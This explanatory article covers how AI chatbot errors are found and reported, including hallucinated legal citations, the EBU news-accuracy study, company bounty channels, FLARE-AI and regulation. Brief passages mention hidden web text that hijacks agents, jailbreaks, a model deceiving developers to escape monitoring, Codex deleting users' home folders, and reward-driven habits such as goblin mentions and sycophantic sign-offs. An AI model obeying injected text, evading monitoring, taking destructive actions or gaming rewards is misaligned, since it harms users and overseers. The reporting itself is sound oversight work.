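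*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that models improve steadily. The study gave the same 92 prompts for legal documents to eight versions of ChatGPT, each of which had been the free default. In the GPT-3.5 versions, around 25% of the citations were fabricated. The share fell to 1.23% in the GPT-4o versions of mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from November 2025. Models released since then may well do better, and many lawyers now use tools that search real cases.

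Fewer detected cases could also mean that the remaining errors are harder to detect. A lawyer can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the argument. Liu and colleagues counted only nonexistent cases and mismatched names in their experiment, so their percentages leave out this subtler kind of error too.

They also tested whether AI could do the checking. They planted errors in excerpts from old briefs, added some AI-written summaries of cases, and gave GPT-5 access to legal search tools. It found 82.8% of the errors, but only 18.2% of the wrong page numbers. Its combined score implies that about 48% of its warnings were right, so a lawyer using it would have had to check about as many false alarms as real errors. It also found several citation errors that had apparently gone unnoticed for years in briefs that lawyers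 submitted to state supreme courts before language models were in use.

Opposing lawyers miss many errors even though they have a strong incentive to find them. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, published by Reason (2026), explains that many citations support side issues that nobody disputes. Checking them all costs the client money, and a lawyer who complains about what turns out to be a typo looks petty. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an appeal in which the judges themselves found at least three apparently fictitious cases in a brief, and ten citations that misrepresented the law. One judge asked the opposing lawyer why they hadn't raised the errors.

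The check is even weaker when the errors are in a judge's own ruling. Belanger (2025), in *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, reports on a judge in Georgia who sided with a party that had seemingly relied on fake citations, in what appears to be the first known case of its kind. An appeal court later threw out the order. In another case, a federal judge withdrew an opinion that contained false quotations and other errors. By then, lawyers for shareholders in a separate lawsuit had cited it to support their argument, according to Techdirt's *Judge Pulls Opinion Full Of AI-Style Hallucinations* (2025). They had no reason to look for faults in a ruling that helped them, but the company they were suing did, and its lawyers warned the court.

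### What a planned sample finds

News organisations can also find errors that readers miss by asking AI assistants questions and having journalists grade every answer. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes the largest such test. The EBU is an alliance of public broadcasters, and 22 of its members and partners took part, from 18 countries and in 14 languages.

The organisers chose 30 questions that audiences had asked, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", without selecting for difficulty. In May and June 2025, each broadcaster put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, usually in its own language. This produced 2,709 usable answers. After the organisers removed the assistants' names, 271 journalists graded the answers on accuracy, sources, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether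 the assistant had added its own opinions.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and some kind of problem in 81%. The most common fault was poor sourcing, which was a significant problem in 31% of answers. Some gave no source, and others cited a page that didn't support the claim. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20% of answers.

The EBU announced the result under the title *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time* (2025). The title overstates the result, because the 45% includes answers with correct facts but missing or wrong links. Gemini also raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sources, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants.

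The results may also not reflect ordinary use, because each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which most users wouldn't do. Broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Hiding the assistants' names prevented journalists from favouring one, but they could still have been strict with all four. However, the project teams rechecked every problem that a journalist had marked as significant.

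Ordinary users would have reported very few of these problems. Developers using the Google coding assistant described earlier pressed a feedback button on about 0.6% of turns. At that rate, users would have clicked on about 16 of the 2,709 answers, sometimes to give praise, while the journalists found significant problems in roughly 1,200. Users who never open the links can't tell that a source is wrong, and those who notice an error may complain to the wrong organisation. BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* found that 35% of British adults instinctively agreed that the news source should be held responsible for mistakes in AI-generated news.

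A sample also includes the good answers, so it gives an error rate. A count of complaints doesn't, because an assistant that gets twice as many as another may simply have twice as many users. The EBU and BBC could compare assistants fairly because each had answered the same questions. They could also compare subjects. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The BBC could also measure progress because it had run a similar test earlier. The share of answers with significant problems in its own sample had fallen from 51% to 37%.

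Broadcasters also had to plan for smaller languages. The sample included Georgian and Lithuanian because journalists in those countries agreed to grade the answers, whether or not any user there had complained. The same method could work for Greenlandic, or for medical questions if doctors graded the answers.

But grading is slow, and by the time the results came out in October 2025, ChatGPT's default model had already changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The EBU wanted to repeat the test on a rolling basis, yet people were still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, as in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

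A sample of this size tends to miss rare errors, as do the tests that companies run before release. A mistake that occurs in one answer in 10,000 has about a 24% chance of appearing at least once in 2,709 answers, and the broadcasters' 30 questions might not have covered its subject.

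## Where can an outsider report an error, and what happens to the report?

Suppose a pharmacist notices that a chatbot recommends twice the safe dose of a common drug. She can press the thumbs-down button under the answer and add a comment. If she wants a reply, or wants other companies to check whether their models make the same mistake, she needs another channel. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all have other channels, but designed most of them for people who find security faults.

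| Channel | What it accepts | Ordinary factual errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Rating buttons and feedback commands (all four companies) | Any complaint about an answer | Yes |
| OpenAI's content form | Content that breaks policy or expectations | Unclear |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Mainly hijacked agents, leaked company secrets and evaded account bans | Only case by case |
| OpenAI's security bounty | Vulnerabilities | No |
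| Anthropic's safety email addresses | Safety issues and similar concerns | Unclear |
| Anthropic's bounty | Vulnerabilities in code and infrastructure | No |
| Google's AI bounty | Attacks on users' accounts and data, or on the model itself | No |
| Microsoft's AI bounty | Vulnerabilities | No |

### What the companies accept

OpenAI's content form is the most likely alternative to the button for an ordinary user. In their survey of reporting systems, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues describe it as a way for the general public to report content that doesn't match OpenAI's policies or expectations. They class its scope as safety incidents, so the pharmacist could reasonably use it, but a student who was given the wrong date for a treaty probably couldn't. The form doesn't allow anonymous reports, and they found no process for sharing reports with other organisations or making them public.

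OpenAI's bug bounties have excluded most faults in its models' answers from the start. When OpenAI launched the first bounty in 2023, it said that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. It directed people to report such issues through a separate form.

In March 2026 the company opened a second bounty for safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities. The categories in OpenAI (2026) include hidden text, for example on a web page, that takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information or do something harmful. The attack has to work at least half the time. People can also report agents that do forbidden things on OpenAI's own website at scale, leaks of the company's confidential information, and ways around account bans. Staff from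 the safety and security bounties sort the reports and can move them between the two.

The public programme does not cover jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for them, limited to particular kinds of harm such as biological risks, and researchers can apply to join.

One clause lets OpenAI reward a flaw outside the listed categories if it creates a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The pharmacist's report could meet the first condition, since a patient might take the dose. It would probably fail the second, because a single wrong answer rarely has a discrete fix. Most wrong answers therefore remain ineligible for a reward because of the objection from 2023.

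The rewards also favour security. The safety bounty pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its security rewards (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A critical vulnerability in ChatGPT, Codex or the API can earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for well-written reports and regular contributors can bring the total to $172,000, about 23 times the top safety reward. The middle of the reward range for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. If hunters respond as they did when Google raised its rewards in 2024, OpenAI will get more reports of serious vulnerabilities, but the number of reports about wrong doses won't rise.

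Anthropic's bounty policy, published in May 2026, explicitly excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. In the policy, Anthropic asks people who find "safety issues, jailbreaks, or similar concerns" to email the company with enough detail to replicate the problem. In July, it published a list of reporting channels that gives a different email address for almost the same purpose. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report. Neither Anthropic address is clearly meant for ordinary factual errors, which leaves users with the rating buttons and, in Claude Code, a feedback command.

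In 2023, Google also put hallucinations and factually inaccurate answers out of scope for its bounty and pointed to a separate reporting channel (Google, 2023). It kept the exclusion when it launched a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. The new programme pays for reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information or copy a model's parameters (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). Bonuses can raise the top reward to $30,000 (TechRadar, *Google launches AI bug bounties*). Google asks people to report problems with content through each product's feedback function, and to include the model and the context.

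Microsoft also runs an AI bounty, but it pays for security vulnerabilities, so a Copilot user who gets a wrong answer has to rely on the feedback buttons. Smaller firms may offer less. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues cite a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, which found that many vendors had no clearly defined reporting channel.

The companies have a good reason not to pay for each wrong answer. If one ChatGPT answer in 1,000 contained a factual error, a modest rate invented for illustration, users would see about 18 million errors a week at the 2025 volume. Anyone could collect bounties by asking questions until the model made a mistake. This is a weaker reason not to pay for evidence of a pattern, such as a model consistently getting doses wrong for one class of drug. Twitter, for example, once ran a bounty for finding bias in its photo-cropping software after users had exposed the problem.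 The number of errors also doesn't explain why a specialist can't report one without payment and get a reference number and a reply.

### After a security report arrives

In its bounty policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, assess it promptly, tell the bounty hunter if it confirms a vulnerability, and try to keep them informed while it works on a fix. It may close AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical. If the hunter agrees, Anthropic names them when it publishes the vulnerability.

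The policy gives no such timetable for safety issues reported by email. Someone who reports a dangerous answer therefore has less assurance of a reply than someone who reports a fault in the login page.

In return, hunters must follow coordinated disclosure. They may not tell the public or any third party that a vulnerability exists until Anthropic confirms in writing that they can. The policy itself sets no deadline for that confirmation. Hunters may still report similar vulnerabilities to other companies.

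The policy also contains a safe harbour, in which Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research by people who make a good-faith effort to follow its rules. Researchers must avoid damaging systems or invading other users' privacy, go no further than they need to prove the vulnerability, and not demand payment as a condition of disclosing it.

This protection has limits for anyone who wants to test a model's answers. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. It promises not to sue, but it might still close the researcher's account, which would prevent them from checking whether a fix worked. The safe harbour is also for research into vulnerabilities, and the policy puts hallucinations out of scope. A pharmacist who asks a few questions about drugs hardly needs legal protection, but a team that sends 50,000 automated prompts to map a model's medical errors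 might break the terms of service and couldn't be sure that the safe harbour applied.

### FLARE-AI

A pharmacist who finds several companies' models recommending the same wrong dose would have to find each company's reporting channel and fill in a different form for each. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues designed *FLARE-AI* to replace these forms with a single one. They first compared 12 reporting systems, four of which belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The others include public databases of AI failures and organisations that coordinate responses to security problems, such as the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA.

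Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine worked for AI developers and 14 were academics. The security researchers among them used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found.

The existing forms differed greatly in length. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while the form from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that tracks attacks on AI systems, had 53. People who report flaws wanted short forms, but those who receive the reports wanted more detail.

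Engineers most need to know the model's exact version and how the person accessed it, but even a long form can omit these details. For Claude, they include the model family, the version, the mode, and whether the person used the website, the API or another company's product. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

Recipients also wanted to know whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to. If attackers can read about it, the company has to act faster. Only Google and CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, asked for this on their forms.

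Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's, CERT's and the AI Incident Database's. Anonymity matters, for example, to a nurse who finds a fault in her hospital's software and fears for her job, but it also makes it harder for the company to ask her what she typed. Nine systems had a way to make reports public, and eight shared reports with other organisations.

These counts describe the forms as the researchers found them, mostly in the summer of 2025. Companies have changed some of their channels since then. For example, Anthropic has closed its older disclosure programme to new reports and moved it into the bounty.

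The new form starts with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could somebody with bad intentions exploit it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If someone answers yes to the third question, the site stops the report and directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. The first two answers determine which further questions appear. If nobody has taken the wrong dose yet and the pharmacist sees no way to exploit the mistake, the form classifies it as a hazard and skips the questions about attackers. She must fill in only six fields but can fill in as many as 30.

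She also rates the severity twice, once for individuals and once for society. Academics had asked for this because a fault such as sycophancy can look minor in one conversation but become serious when it affects millions of people.

The software then writes the report in a standard format that other programs can read. It uses her answers to suggest recipients, such as the model's developer, a security coordinator or an incident database. It sends the report to the ones she chooses, by email or through a direct connection to their systems. She can also download the report and send it herself, in which case the site doesn't need to store the report or identify her.

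FLARE-AI is the broadest of the channels described here because it accepts reports of every kind of flaw, and even a wrong date could count. Several organisations have agreed to connect their systems to it, but recipients still apply their own rules, and FLARE-AI can't make them act on a report. For example, a company that excludes hallucinations from its bounty can ignore a report about one.

Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster triage, which Longpre, Zhu and colleagues leave to future work. They fixed confusing terms and missing options that came up in their sessions with security researchers, but those researchers had already found flaws and agreed to report them. Most users who notice an error don't even press a button to report it, so a form with six compulsory fields is unlikely to get them to start. It should be more useful to specialists who want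 to report something but don't know where. Most of the experts consulted were from North America and Europe, so the form may also suit reporters elsewhere less well.

### Proposals for a wider system

FLARE-AI grew out of earlier proposals that AI companies handle flaws more the way software companies handle vulnerabilities. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) make three such proposals in *Position*. The 34 authors come from software security, machine learning, law, social science and policy.

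"In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" makes three proposals. The first is a standard report for AI flaws, along with agreed rules of engagement for the people who look for them. The second is that companies run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and give researchers a safe harbour. The third is a better system for passing reports to everyone affected, since some flaws, including many jailbreaks, work on several companies' models. A shared coordination centre could do this.

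A trial at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference suggests how such a programme might work. According to Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, the organisers gave participants a document stating what the model was for and what counted as a flaw. Participants had to submit statistical evidence rather than a single odd answer. An independent panel settled disputes, so the company did not have to judge complaints about its own product. However, the conference lasted only a few days, and a company would have to run such a programme all year.

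#### The cost of triage

The most practical objection is that reading the reports takes a lot of work. Google has already suspended its open-source bounty because of invalid AI-generated reports, and a programme that accepted every kind of flaw could attract many more.

Sending each report to several recipients could make this worse. If only 15 of 100 reports are right, staff read 85 wrong reports when each goes to one company, but wrong reports are read 425 times in total when each goes to five. Security researchers also warned the designers of FLARE-AI about large numbers of near-identical reports with slightly different prompts, and suggested software that groups reports with similar meanings so that staff can handle them together.

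Structured forms make honest reports quicker to sort than rambling emails, but they do little to keep out fabricated ones, because an AI model can fill in a form as easily as it can write an email. A better safeguard is to require the exact prompt and settings, so that the company can run the prompt automatically many times before anyone reads the report. This would weed out invented answers with little effort, but it wouldn't show whether a real answer was wrong.

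Companies could also accept a wide range of flaws without paying for them, since curl still gets plenty of reports without a bounty.

#### Legal exposure

A company may worry that a written report will later show it knew about a danger and did nothing. This gives its lawyers a reason to restrict official reporting channels. But users post their complaints in public anyway, so restricting these channels protects the company less than it seems to. It also means engineers hear about the danger later.

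A voluntary safe harbour protects researchers only from action by the company that grants it. Tests of AI agents often involve other firms' services, and OpenAI's safety bounty requires some of these tests to follow those firms' terms. No company can promise that a public prosecutor won't bring charges. Standard rules across the industry would reduce this uncertainty but couldn't remove it without a change in the law.

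#### Misuse of published flaws

Attackers could exploit unfixed flaws described in a report, and Longpre, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting reports in one place creates a target. They reduce the risk by not storing reports centrally and by letting each reporter choose who receives a report, although every recipient still has to keep its copy safe.

One argument for publishing flaws is that, according to research on ordinary software, disclosure has led companies to release patches much faster. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw gives the company time to fix it before publishing. This works less well for AI models, because a company may make a flaw rarer without eliminating it. Someone then has to decide how rare the flaw must be before it is safe to describe publicly.

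This objection hardly applies to most factual errors. If the pharmacist publishes the wrong dose together with the right one, she warns patients and gives attackers nothing useful. These errors are therefore among the safest flaws to discuss openly, but the companies' formal programmes mostly leave them out.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could pose risks on a very large scale. These companies can show they meet the duties by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it.

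The code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to keep monitoring their models after release. It suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels and running bug bounties. This monitoring is meant to assess large-scale risks, so a company could follow the code without answering complaints about small errors, such as a wrong date.

The code also contains a safe harbour for independent outside evaluators. Signatories agree not to retaliate against them in court or by technical means, such as blocking their access, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, including not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing personal data. The company normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Both protections go further than the safe harbour in Anthropic's bounty policy, but they are written for evaluators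 who study large-scale risks, not for every user who tests a chatbot.

Signatories must also report serious incidents to the authorities, including deaths, serious harm to people's health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a system through which developers of the most advanced models, or any member of the public, can report a "critical safety incident". Developers have 15 days to report one, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

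The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and a loss of control over a model, if either leads to injury or death. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if the deception materially increases such a risk.

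New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

None of the three requires a company to correct an ordinary factual error or reply to the person who found it. In Europe, the pharmacist's discovery would become a legal matter only if the wrong dose seriously harmed somebody. If a patient died, a company following the EU code would have ten days to report the death after learning that its model might have been involved. In California, a single death caused by a wrong answer would probably not count as a critical safety incident.

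## How can a company turn reports into corrections and tests?

Suppose the pharmacist's report reaches a company that wants to act on it. The safe limit for the drug is four tablets a day, and the chatbot told her eight. Staff have to check whether they already know about the error, reproduce it, find its cause and fix it. They also need a test that will fail if the error comes back.

### Duplicates and reproduction

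Systems at large firms can produce thousands of fault reports a day, according to *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a research review, so people or software must match new reports with old ones. AI models can help. *TianoForge* (2026) tested ten models on bug reports from an open-source firmware project, and in one of two set-ups, three models never wrongly flagged a report as a duplicate. This matters because a wrong match can lead a company to overlook a new fault. Even a true duplicate is worth keeping, since it may include the exact prompt missing from the first report.

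An engineer then runs the pharmacist's prompt on the same version of the model, in the same product, with the same settings. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, support staff asked a user to reproduce the problem in a new chat and send them the session ID. The ID lets engineers look up what happened, but some faults may not appear in a new chat. Claude Code's forgetfulness appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

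Companies can also make the reporting tool record the circumstances of each problem. In autumn 2025, programmers complained that Codex had got worse after OpenAI launched a new model for it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the hardware that had produced the answer. All OpenAI employees switched to the same set-up as customers. The team was soon triaging more than 100 issues a day, while a separate group thought up possible causes and tested them one by one.

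The group found several small problems and no big one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Performance also dropped in long sessions because Codex kept summarising them to save space. A bug that affected under 0.25% of sessions made the model switch languages mid-sentence. The group also ruled out some possible causes, such as web search and recent prompt changes.

Some complaints stem from users' own settings or mistakes rather than from the model. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined failures reported by users of open models and found that such errors caused 27.1% of the failures in one generation of the Llama series and 11.8% in the next. The share is probably lower for chatbots such as ChatGPT, because their users have fewer settings to get wrong than people who run a model on their own computers.

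### Deblinder

Even if the engineer gets the wrong dose again, the error could be an isolated mistake or one example of a wider fault. The organisers of the 2024 flaw-finding event at DEF CON had to draw the same distinction before they could judge submissions, as they explain in *To Err is AI* (2024).

Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, presented Deblinder, an early tool for telling the two apart. It works with image models. The researchers trained a model that could tell with over 99% accuracy whether a person in a photograph was wearing glasses. They showed some of its mistakes to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked why the model might have failed. Each worker was paid $1 to describe three images, which took about five minutes. Their 163 reports mentioned things like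 rimless or reflective glasses.

Deblinder picks out key phrases from the reports and places those with similar meanings close together on a map. For example, "frames" appears near "rims", and "helmet" near "hat". A developer who notices a cluster can open the reports behind it and form a hypothesis, such as "the model overlooks clear frames".

The reports alone can't confirm the hypothesis because they describe only failures. Twenty people might mention clear frames even though the model recognises clear frames as reliably as dark ones. The workers could also be wrong about the cause, for example if the model failed because the glasses in those pictures all sat low on the nose. Deblinder offers two checks. The developer can search the photo site Flickr for new pictures of people in clear frames and count how often the model fails. Or they can edit a picture, say by darkening the frames,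 and see whether the model's answer changes.

Ten practitioners tried the tool, eight of them doctoral students. Seven suggested thin, clear or missing rims as a weakness, five suggested dark lenses, and four suggested covered eyes. All ten found that the process matched how they already looked for errors. One, who worked for a self-driving car company, said colleagues did much the same by hand, usually "after the fact". Three weren't sure how specific a hypothesis should be, for example whether to write "face is obstructed" or "hair is covering their face". The researchers concluded from the interviews that such reports work best where users can understand the model's inputs and see its outputs. For example, most people can judge a photo caption, but few could say why a model has misread financial data.

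The researchers then tested whether these hypotheses could improve the model. They retrained it with 673 extra images, more than half of which showed clear glasses or covered faces, and compared it with a version retrained with 644 ordinary pictures of people with and without glasses. The targeted images helped more at almost every size of training set, though extra images of either kind made less difference as the original set grew to tens of thousands. The researchers evaluated the models on a general test, so the result doesn't show how many of the clear-glasses mistakes disappeared. The study also didn't test whether outsiders can discover errors, because the researchers had picked out the failures before the workers saw them.

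### Models that sort reports

Language models now do much of this grouping. OpenAI (2025) describes an internal assistant that sorts millions of support tickets a year by product and theme. After GPT-5 launched, product teams learned the main themes of user feedback in days instead of weeks. When businesses were slow to adopt connectors, which link ChatGPT to their other software, the assistant traced the problem to a faulty set-up process. OpenAI reports the results "lined up" with manual sorting but gives no error rate.

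By 2026 OpenAI had a broader system, which its employee Stuart Sy described at a conference run by Arize, a company that sells AI monitoring tools. A model reads conversations from users who have let OpenAI train on their data, and looks for replies such as "No, that's wrong". This produced two to three times as much usable feedback. The system sorts complaints into a fixed list of categories, and also searches for new clusters, because the list can't cover faults that nobody expected. In one case, someone forwarded a screenshot of an image that looked wrong in ChatGPT's voice mode. Codex found related complaints, used them to find the right logs, traced the fault in the code and wrote a proposed fix.

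Published results for such sorting vary a lot. In *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026), a model picked out customers' concerns with an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean perfect precision and coverage. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, asked GPT-4o mini to read whole chatbot conversations and mark every message that contained feedback. It found only 35.9% of them, and 61.1% of the messages it marked did contain feedback. GPT-4o mini is a small, outdated model, so current ones should do better, but a company still needs to check a sample by hand.

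A complaint can also be genuine without describing an error. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan, the first answer wasn't wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort complaints from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as applicable to everyone who asked the same question.

### From cause to remedy

Once the reports are grouped, engineers can look for what the reports in each group have in common. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that Codex had deleted people's files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said this mostly happened when people gave Codex full access without its usual protections (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model then tried to change the setting that tells programs where the user's home folder is, and deleted the folder by mistake.

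OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a stranger fault to its cause. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked its verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%, which didn't seem alarming. By GPT-5.4 the word appeared far more often, and 66.7% of the mentions came from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of all responses. Per response, Nerdy used the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

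This led the engineers to compare training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality had favoured the answers that mentioned the creatures. Later training that reused the model's own writing probably helped the habit spread to answers outside that personality.

OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, and it too kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt to suppress these mentions.

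The company with the pharmacist's report has a similar choice of remedies:

| Remedy | What it could mean for the wrong dose | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Tell the model the correct limit | Works only in products that use that prompt, and can harm other answers |
| Product | Show the official leaflet beside any answer about doses | Leaves the wrong answer in place |
| Retrieval | Make the model look up doses in a drug database | Fails if the database is wrong or the model ignores it |
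| Training | Correct the data or rewards that caused the error | Slow, and can change unrelated answers |

A company can combine fixes, for instance by adding the limit to the prompt the same day and correcting the training data for the next model.

### Learning from users' reactions

OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up clicks and GPT-4o is one warning against skipping the diagnosis and training the model directly on user reactions, though that would be quicker. Meta tried something similar with the heart emoji that people can attach to its chatbot's answers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. They trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward.

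In a trial with real users, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the ordinary version but scored lower on helpfulness and safety. A version with less weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the ordinary version. Its helpfulness score fell less, but its safety score fell about as much. The researchers warn that too much of this training can teach a model to end its answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!".

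Users' feedback can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that people tended to praise a chatbot when it went along with a request it should have refused. Training on the content of complaints improved a model's answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

The biggest problem is that users may not know whether the answer was right. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated small models that retrained every night on the day's attempts that seemed to have succeeded. In a customer service simulation, customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked, and a second model judged each attempt by the customer's reaction. It interpreted the reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it chose for training, the first model had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway.

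The method did better in a shopping simulation, where users knew what they had received. The most cautious version of the second model ignored any reaction that wasn't a clear verdict. Four of the five runs that used it stayed close to the best achievable result for two weeks, but their results had declined by day 60. A patient who thanks a chatbot for advice about a dose is more like the customer who can't see the outcome, so someone qualified should confirm a medical correction before it goes into the training data.

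### Has the fault gone, or only the one answer?

After the repair, the chatbot answers the pharmacist's question with "four tablets," but it may still give a wrong answer if she asks how many a patient can take over three days.

Research on knowledge editing, which changes some of the numbers inside a model to replace a single fact, shows how wide this gap can be. *SUIT* (2025) compares three editing methods on 100 edits. With two of them, the model was always right when a question used another name for the subject, but it was right only 21% and 26% of the time on facts that followed logically from the new one. With the third method, MEMIT, the model was right on 19% of those facts and kept only 7% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same.

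Companies don't usually correct their models this way, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary retraining. But the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that models get related facts right more often when the new fact is in the prompt than when it is edited into the model. That is a reason to prefer supplying the correction through the prompt or retrieval when only one fact is wrong.

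Three kinds of question would test the repair of the wrong dose:

- **Reworded questions**, such as "What's the most I can take in 24 hours?", with the drug's brand name, a misspelling or another language.
- **Related questions**, such as how many tablets are safe over three days, or whether someone who has already had five today can take another.
- **Questions whose answers should not change**, such as the limits for other drugs.

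Related questions should have answers that the model can't copy from the correction. *PropMEND* (2025) found that 31.9% of the related questions in a standard set had answers that appeared word for word in the correction. If the correct dose is four tablets a day, a question whose answer is "twelve tablets over three days" is a better test than another whose answer is "four". Engineers should also ask about similar drugs, in case the wrong dose was one example of a wider fault. They should ask each question many times and keep some questions secret from the people making the repair, who might otherwise fix only the answers being tested.

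The company then adds the questions to the tests it runs before each release. After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to that product's system prompt, and to gradually introduce any change that might make the model less capable.

Sy considers a repair successful only if complaints of that kind become rarer after release. A company has to measure the number of complaints relative to the amount of use and check that they haven't simply moved to another category.

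Finally, the company should tell the pharmacist what it found and ask her to try again. She may think of a related question that the engineers didn't test. Without such a reply, people don't know what the company did about a report. One user in the GPT-5.5 thread later wrote that they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had fixed the issue.

### Estimating what everyone missed

The company still doesn't know how many errors have gone unreported. If two groups check the model independently, it can estimate the number with a method ecologists use to count animals. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks.

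Suppose one group of pharmacists finds 40 errors and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The first group found 12 of the second group's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the errors, its 40 errors imply a total of 100. In general, if the groups find n₁ and n₂ errors and share m, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m,

which here is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the groups found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different errors, so about 42 remain.

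The estimate depends heavily on how well the company matches duplicate reports. If staff recognise only eight of the 12 shared errors, it rises to 150. False reports also raise the estimate, because two groups rarely submit the same one.

With no overlap, the formula would divide by zero. A common correction adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, which gives about 97 for the pharmacists. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies it to a case where one reviewer found nothing and another found 12 defects. The estimate is 12, which would mean that the second reviewer had found every defect, but the first reviewer's failure to find any is no real evidence for that.

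The estimate is too low when both groups look in the same places or find the same errors easy. Imagine 100 errors, half easy and half hard, and two groups that each find 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each group finds 50 errors, and on average they share 34. The formula gives a total of about 74. The groups have found 66 between them, so about eight seem to remain, when there are actually 34. If neither group reads Greenlandic, errors in Greenlandic don't affect the estimate, however many there are. The estimate is too high when one group checks mostly heart drugs and the other mostly antibiotics, because they share few errors.

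Another method estimates the chance that the next error a user meets will be new. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) divides the number of errors seen exactly once by the total number of error encounters. If testers meet errors 500 times and 20 errors appear only once, the chance is at most about 4% on average. In simulations with 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%.

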